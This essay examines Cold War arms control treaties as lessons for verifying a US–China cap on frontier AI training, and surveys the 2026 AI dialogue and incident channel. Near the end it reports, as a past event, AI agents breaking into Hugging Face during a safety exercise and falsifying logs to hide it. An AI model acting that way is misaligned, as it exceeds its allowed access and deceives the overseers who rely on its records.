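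The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which left each side vulnerable and gave its rival less reason to build more missiles. A country that could block most of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would probably add missiles to get through the defence.

The treaty lasted 30 years and survived the Soviet breach at Krasnoyarsk. It ended when the United States withdrew under a clause that allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that President Bush justified withdrawal by pointing to future missile attacks from terrorists or rogue states, which a limit on Russia would not prevent. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that had not yet entered into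 force.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Inspectors watched crews destroy them, visited declared bases and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The total ban made their work easier because a single banned missile would prove a breach, so they didn't need to count how many there were.

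The inspections ended after 13 years, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of other breaches. Inspections might have helped settle the dispute, but they were no longer taking place. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

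The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year and required a data exchange every six months (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The numerical limits still held approximately. According to a US compliance report for 2024, Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it for part of the time (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

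New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that President Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty instead. Within days, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia was keeping to the limits for now. The association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* reports that the United States has said it is prepared to expand its forces if the president orders it. In May, Alberque and colleagues still described a world with no US–Russian arms control for the first time since 1972.

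### A secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is multilateral, but the Soviet Union's conduct under it is a useful comparison. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspection system. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders expanded the weapons programme it banned, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

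The Soviet Union signed both the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty in 1972. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the ABM Treaty, while it was still under construction, because it was too large to hide. Satellites cannot see a fermenter inside a building, however, and one that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine.

The treaties also differed in the Soviet Union's incentives to comply. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so Soviet restraint could not win cuts to an American programme. An open Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty could have led the United States to build a larger missile defence, whereas a secret breach of the biological convention would have few consequences for the Soviet Union unless someone exposed it.

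### Did the treaties only record what both sides wanted?

Rivals choose which treaties to sign and may limit only weapons they no longer want, so the selection problem in studies of the NPT arises here too. For example, President George W. Bush had announced the American cuts before the two sides negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The treaty had no verification system of its own, and its ceiling was due to apply on a single day, 31 December 2012. The ABM Treaty also required less than it seemed to. The United States closed its only permitted missile-defence site in 1976, after a few months, because the system was expensive and unlikely to stop a Soviet attack.

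Governments can also cut weapons without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements.

The INF Treaty is stronger evidence that treaties matter. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including modern SS-20s deployed since 1976. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, but he had little reason to scrap new missiles while American ones in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Each government was willing to give up its missiles if the other did the same. A treaty can therefore change what governments do even when both want the result, because it commits each to a step it would not take alone.

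The end of New START is another test of whether such treaties restrain governments. If the treaty had only recorded what the two governments wanted, their arsenals should stay near the old limits without it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judges that both seem ready to deploy more weapons, which suggests that the limits did restrain them. But it is too early to be sure, and even a build-up after 2026 would not prove that the treaty had prevented one before, because China's growing arsenal has also changed what Washington wants.

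### When limits held

Nuclear limits lasted longest when minor cheating was of little use. With 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, a few dozen extra would not have let either country disarm the other. Hatz describes Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

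Missile silos, submarines and large radars take years to build, so a country that discovered cheating could usually respond before the cheater gained much. Slow construction also made the treaties' short notice periods for withdrawal tolerable. START I required six months and New START only three, according to Finke, but neither side could transform its arsenal that quickly.

Countries outside the treaties did more damage, because a bilateral limit is harder to keep when a third country can take advantage of it. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* traces the first blow to the arms control system to 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and North Korea tested a longer-range missile. The United States cited rogue states when it left the ABM Treaty and China when it left the INF Treaty. Straight Arrow News reports that the Trump administration now says future arms control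 is impossible without China.

Regular meetings also helped, especially when officials kept them separate from other disputes. The ABM Treaty had a standing commission for complaints, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement had an annual review. At the 1980 review, the Americans declined the more lavish parts of the social programme in protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Their Soviet hosts were offended and, according to Winkler, kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded the country.

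## Whether a treaty limiting AI could be verified and kept

Treaties limiting frontier AI exist only as researchers' drafts. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and other countries would join later.

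The case for a US–China limit of this kind rests on six claims:

1. Both governments see a danger that they share.
2. The limit applies to something that drives the danger.
3. Each government can detect a breach in time to respond.
4. The checks do not expose too many of a country's secrets.
5. A breach costs a government more than it gains.
6. Countries outside the agreement cannot overtake its members.

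An agreement needs all six. Excellent inspections, for example, would achieve little if a third country could train the banned models instead.

### Do both governments fear the same thing?

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. Both have since shown more concern, but they may want different remedies. A government that mainly fears terrorists will want to control who can use AI, while one that mainly fears its rival will want to train faster. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think an AI agreement comparable to the NPT is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

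However, two governments can support the same limit for different reasons. A halt would also slow job losses and the spread of tools for cyberattacks, so a leader who doubts that AI could escape human control might still want one. Attitudes can change quickly after a shock. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

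That discussion failed. According to Boudreaux, the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A cap on AI could raise the same suspicion. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Finke, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. China could see a cap as a way to freeze that gap, while Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks for the United States.

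### Why the drafts limit computing power

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, which training compute indicates only roughly. Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. Finke adds that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below the cap.

Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous abilities come later and can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A government can, however, count chips and operations before training starts.

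Scher and colleagues accept that a cap alone is not enough, so their draft also bans research that would make AI more capable. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview and for intelligence agencies to follow. Such monitoring would probably reveal a large secret programme. But a few people working on a completely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such a group would be harder to find.

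### The trade-off between transparency and security

A government will trust an arms limit only if it can see enough of its rival's weapons to know the rival is complying. But what it sees may also help it attack or overtake the rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they threaten the inspected country's security. If no level of inspection does both, the two countries keep arming, even though both would gain from a limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for their argument in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

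Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies with both civilian and military uses. It depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, or how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes much that is unrelated to the treaty. Control is hardest when both are true.

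AI has both problems, though not equally at every point where inspectors might look.

| Object | What inspectors need to know | What they could expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How many there are and who has them | The country's total computing capacity |
| Data centres | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one | Company secrets, customers' data, military work and the site's weak points |
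| Model weights | What the model can do | The model itself, if someone copies the file |

AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have far more high-speed memory and special circuits for AI calculations. Identifying what they are being used for is much harder, because the same chip can run a customer-service chatbot and train a banned model on the same day.

A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues, another group in Hatz's review, propose that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. A government facing that threat would hesitate to tell its rival where all its chips are. But the largest data centres are visible from space, so registering them would reveal less than registering the small ones.

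Model weights are the hardest case. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a new technical body could demand copies of any model whose training it monitors, and it would have to share all its information with the US and Chinese governments. Read literally, this could give China an American company's model. The damage would be limited because the cap would keep new models fairly small, but companies would be unlikely to accept the clause as written.

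Some verification methods would let inspectors learn less about activities the treaty doesn't cover. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at a missile factory's gate could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not enter the factory. Instruments outside a data centre could similarly measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself.

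Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic checks there. This protects military secrets, but a government would be most likely to hide a banned training run at a military site.

### How a cap on training compute would work

Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 20,000 H100-equivalents, or as much computing capacity as 20,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that such chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, which are connected to form a cluster in a data centre.

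Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Chinese government would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register would list the chips' location, number and type, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. China would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip.

If the company then wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, the run would be under the ban but above 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins. The company would have to submit all its code and data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only training methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

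During the run, inspectors could compare the chips' power use and network traffic with what the company had declared. They could also repeat part of the work to see whether it gave the same result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables wherever training was forbidden. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

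In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge these measures technically sufficient for data centres that inspectors know about, since the power can always be cut. They are also fairly confident that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, because few companies control the key steps of production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

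The hardest task is finding chips that are already hidden. The table shows how soon a hidden facility could exceed a cap, based on the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips. Very large clusters would lose some of that speed, so the times are approximate.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | What could reveal the facility | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
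| 100,000 | A very large site with enormous power use | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites work well for detecting data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help because a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 10 megawatts day and night.

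Sales records don't account for every chip either. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden facilities of 100,000 chips each. They say that if a government deliberately concealed its chips, nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

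Whether a cap can be verified therefore depends largely on how high it is. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed that cap within a few months, a government would need about 100,000 chips, which are hard to conceal. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a container of 100 chips would be enough. But 10²⁷ FLOP is ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, and models trained with slightly less compute could already be dangerous, so a cap high enough to verify may not prevent a catastrophe.

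The draft would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites that a country has not declared. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other government would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

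### Which tools already exist

Satellites, sales records, informants and human inspectors are already available for verifying a treaty limiting AI. Cameras and seals are routine in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Applying these tools to data centres would take money and access more than new science.

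Most of the tools that would protect secrets are still proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the vast majority of the methods it reviews still need years of research and development. These methods include chips that can run models but not train them, and data centres that both sides trust. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would need two to five years of development to withstand a state that tried to cheat secretly, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025.

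A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on foreign inspectors inside data centres, the verification method that exposes the most sensitive information. Waiting for chips with built-in monitoring would make inspection more acceptable, but chips without it would keep spreading in the meantime.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need about 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under their draft, after a little more than four years. Over the same period, work that now needs 10,000 chips would need 100. A cheater could then hide the work from satellites by moving it from a building into a container.

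Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery after the treaty took effect could make the cap obsolete very quickly.

Distributed training would also make the treaty harder to verify. Someone could divide 1,000 H100-equivalents among 63 sites, each with no more than 16, and train one model over the internet. The draft treaty forbids this, and its limits on memory and connection speed would make it harder. But each site would be below the size that governments must register, so inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

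Officials could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a wide range of tasks and lowering the cap whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. This would keep the cap relevant, but each cut would also make smaller facilities illegal, and those are harder to find. Scher and colleagues' solution is the ban on research, which would slow progress in algorithms and so let the cap last longer. The cap's long-term success would therefore depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check.

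Nuclear treaties did not face this problem to the same degree. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds each year, and a warhead cannot be copied like a computer file. Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose objections Hatz collects, also point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. These are good reasons not to assume that inspections like those for nuclear weapons would work as well for AI.

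AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because fewer companies make the key equipment. Belfield notes that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He adds that his case would be much weaker if frontier training stopped depending on huge amounts of compute or if distributed training improved. Hatz defends the nuclear analogy as useful even where the two fields differ, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

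### Cheating and countries outside the treaty

As with any deep agreement, the punishment for cheating would have to outweigh the temptation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the response to a breach would normally begin with measures such as sanctions but could extend to sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A nuclear power might not believe another's threat to bomb its data centres, and carrying out the threat could start the war the treaty was meant to help prevent. Finke assumes, more cautiously, that a breach would mainly damage the reputation of the government responsible.

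Scher and colleagues reply that a country would gain nothing by cheating, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy the cheater too. This argument deters only leaders who believe it, and a president who trusts his own engineers to control the system will still expect an enormous gain from cheating. Another proposal would let each government hold a digital key to the other's AI infrastructure, so that either could stop the other's training by withholding its key. This would make a breach much harder, but the necessary hardware does not yet exist.

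Other countries could also catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A purely bilateral treaty would therefore gain time but could not last long on its own.

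The supply of chips gives the United States and China some power over other countries. The draft would generally forbid members to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. Taiwan complicates this because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the NPT.

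### How a limit could end

A limit on AI could last after AI had become safe, denying people its benefits, or end too early, bringing back the danger. Finke looked to earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer for guidance. None of them lists conditions for ending the treaty once its purpose is achieved. Their terms for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave.

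Treaties vary widely in their exit terms. No member could end the Washington Naval Treaty by leaving it during its first 14 years or so, and leaving required two years' notice but no reason. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and an explanation to the UN Security Council. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change had to wait three years before they could give a year's notice. Under the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a country at war cannot leave until the war is over.

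Finke judges possible conditions for raising a cap on compute by how accurate they are, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave each government, and whether earlier treaties used them. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it bears no relation to whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents would be even weaker evidence of safety than it is now, because the dangerous models would not yet exist. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough.

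Finke therefore recommends starting the limit before anyone settles how to relax it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members did not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. During those five years, a member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

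The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members need to be free to respond before the data centre is ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A longer notice period could let the outsider catch up while the members were still bound. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, only about 28% had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

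The reasoning applies to a newcomer that still has to build data centres. A member that leaves already has them, and with 100,000 chips it could pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of its notice period ending. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and note that scrapping all AI chips and the factories that make them could extend the delay to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing models.

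Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap over those five years. If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began would need only about 4 × 10²¹ by the time the members met to agree on the conditions for raising the cap. That is less than half the amount at which monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the members would have to lower the cap several times before that meeting.

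## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have promised each other regular talks on AI, a line for warnings about AI incidents, and human involvement in some military decisions. These promises are political, and none limits how capable a model either country may train.

### From Woodside to Beijing

The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about it, according to the Los Angeles Times. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the next year, but the Chinese delegation showed little interest in runaway AI and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

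American officials disagree about the reasons for this. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks that losing control of AI seemed abstract to them because China was concentrating on using AI throughout its economy, while American companies were trying to build systems that could do any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in such systems. He thinks Chinese laboratories were not trailing by choice, since their leaders say openly that they lack computing power. A frightening enough model could change Beijing's mind if Sullivan is right, whereas China may want chips in return for its cooperation if Remler is.

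In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this commitment, a military could still let AI sort radar data or recommend targets, as long as a president made the decision. The commitment is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

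Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic presented Mythos in 2026. Remler says the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted the two countries to have a channel for AI, as they do in other fields. Nobody had settled how formal it would be.

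On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no date for the talks and no mention of an emergency channel.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

The AI talks then became part of the trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade, and their teams also talked about AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

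Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing the Chinese commerce ministry, that Bessent and He would set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held its first session. Two senior officials who meet anyway would therefore lead the dialogue, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the talks on AI. The American and Soviet navies avoided that problem by keeping their annual reviews of incidents at sea apart from other disputes.

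Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the evening of the 25th, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which make the same two commitments in nearly the same words. The two sides used different names, and their officials described the purpose differently.

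| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
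| Global governance | The dialogue must not drift towards it | The dialogue is a pathway to it, and the UN should have a central role |

Only the American side says the leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence". The claim comes from the fact sheet, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, while researchers use it more narrowly. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the claim, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

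The disagreement about global governance could cause more trouble. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo presents the two countries' AI dialogue as a step towards a fairer global system. If China proposed sharing the results with the United Nations, the Americans might see this as a move towards the kind of control Kratsios rejected.

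Yeni Şafak also reports, citing the US administration, that the November talks would be the first. But the White House's own phrase, "the next exchange", fits the Chinese account of a session in September.

Before the summit, Trump also said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Xi's remarks at the White House, as quoted in Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*, were about keeping AI development under human control.

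The two governments' wording did move closer in one respect. After the May summit, the White House wrote that relations should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not find in Chinese accounts. In September the American text added "respect", a word Chinese officials often use, and Guo then cited all three principles.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump called for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the fact sheet, *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026). The fact sheet's section on AI contains no comparable proposal.

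### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He hoped the dialogue would also prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

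These versions would permit different things. Suppose a general approves an attack and AI-guided drones then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the last version, because a human was involved in launching it, but it would probably breach the first, because no human helped choose the targets.

No written statement from the meeting included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted by Rediff, Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but did not specifically mention military decisions. The public evidence for a military commitment therefore comes mainly from Bessent.

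Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an opponent does. He fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Requiring only that a human be present would not solve this, because an officer with thirty seconds to decide may approve the recommendation without questioning it. Liao also says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators will find it hard to decide where human judgement matters most.

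No known English-language report describes a separate November session of the AI dialogue. The presidents' conversation may have served as the promised exchange, since The Korea Times had already interpreted the phrase in the fact sheet as referring to their meeting.

Their next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, as myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* reports. The tariff truce between the two countries expires in January unless they extend it again. Bessent and He are responsible for both trade and AI, so a breakdown over tariffs would be an early test of whether the AI dialogue can continue when trade talks fail.

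### Chip controls three days before the summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Previously, a company that could not import these chips might still have used them in a third country to train a model.

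Bessent said the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

The export controls are the strictest limit on AI between the two countries, but Washington imposed them without China's consent and they slow only China. Earlier controls had helped derail the Geneva talks, yet the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new controls. China may therefore be willing to discuss warnings and military safeguards while the chip dispute continues, but it would find a cap on training that froze the American lead harder to accept.

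The controls could also make a future treaty harder to verify. If Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, American officials will have fewer sales records to help them find hidden data centres.

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. He also called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A government that sees its lead as a defence has little reason to accept limits that would reduce that lead.

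### What kind of commitments these are

The table leaves out the chip controls, which are American law and not an agreement.

| Commitment | Warning or limit | Status | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Limit on how AI is used | Political | Very little, because the software is secret |
| AI dialogue (agreed in May 2026, set up in September) | Neither, since it only exchanges views | Political | Whether officials meet, but not how frank they are |
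| Incident channel (September 2026) | Warning | Political | Whether the line works, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
| Faster work on military crisis communications (September 2026) | Warning | Political | Whether new lines open and someone answers |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Limit on how AI is used | Political, and known mainly from Bessent's remarks | Very little |

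The two limits, on nuclear and battlefield weapons, are the hardest commitments to check. This may matter less for nuclear weapons, because a president has his own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. But a commander may gain an advantage by letting battlefield weapons act without waiting for a human, so each side has more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

### What the incident channel still lacks

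Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Experts interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington research institute, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

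The choice of trigger would affect how often officials used the line. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese company's servers without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's lower threshold would give officials more practice with the line, but it would also require each government to admit more embarrassing failures to its rival.

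A government can only warn about incidents it knows of, and Triolo says that both countries would first need laws requiring their major AI companies to report serious ones. AI agents may also try to hide their activity, as those that entered Hugging Face did by falsifying logs.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning is most useful after an accident, when the sender wants the other side to know that nobody ordered an attack. If criminals launch an attack, the two governments might need to work together to stop it. If one government ordered the attack, it could falsely claim over the same line that a machine had escaped, so the receiver would need some way to check.

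It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement identified who would run it or what would follow an alert. Triolo suggests giving the job to technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They could quickly judge a report about an escaped agent, but they might lack the authority to reassure the other side's military. Sisson thinks both leaders should hear quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, so the technical staff would need a way to reach the leaders directly.

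No published text obliges either government to answer an alert from the other, and Beijing has left American calls unanswered in earlier crises. A duty to acknowledge an alert within an hour, for example, would tell the sender that someone had read it without forcing the receiver to accept the sender's explanation. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

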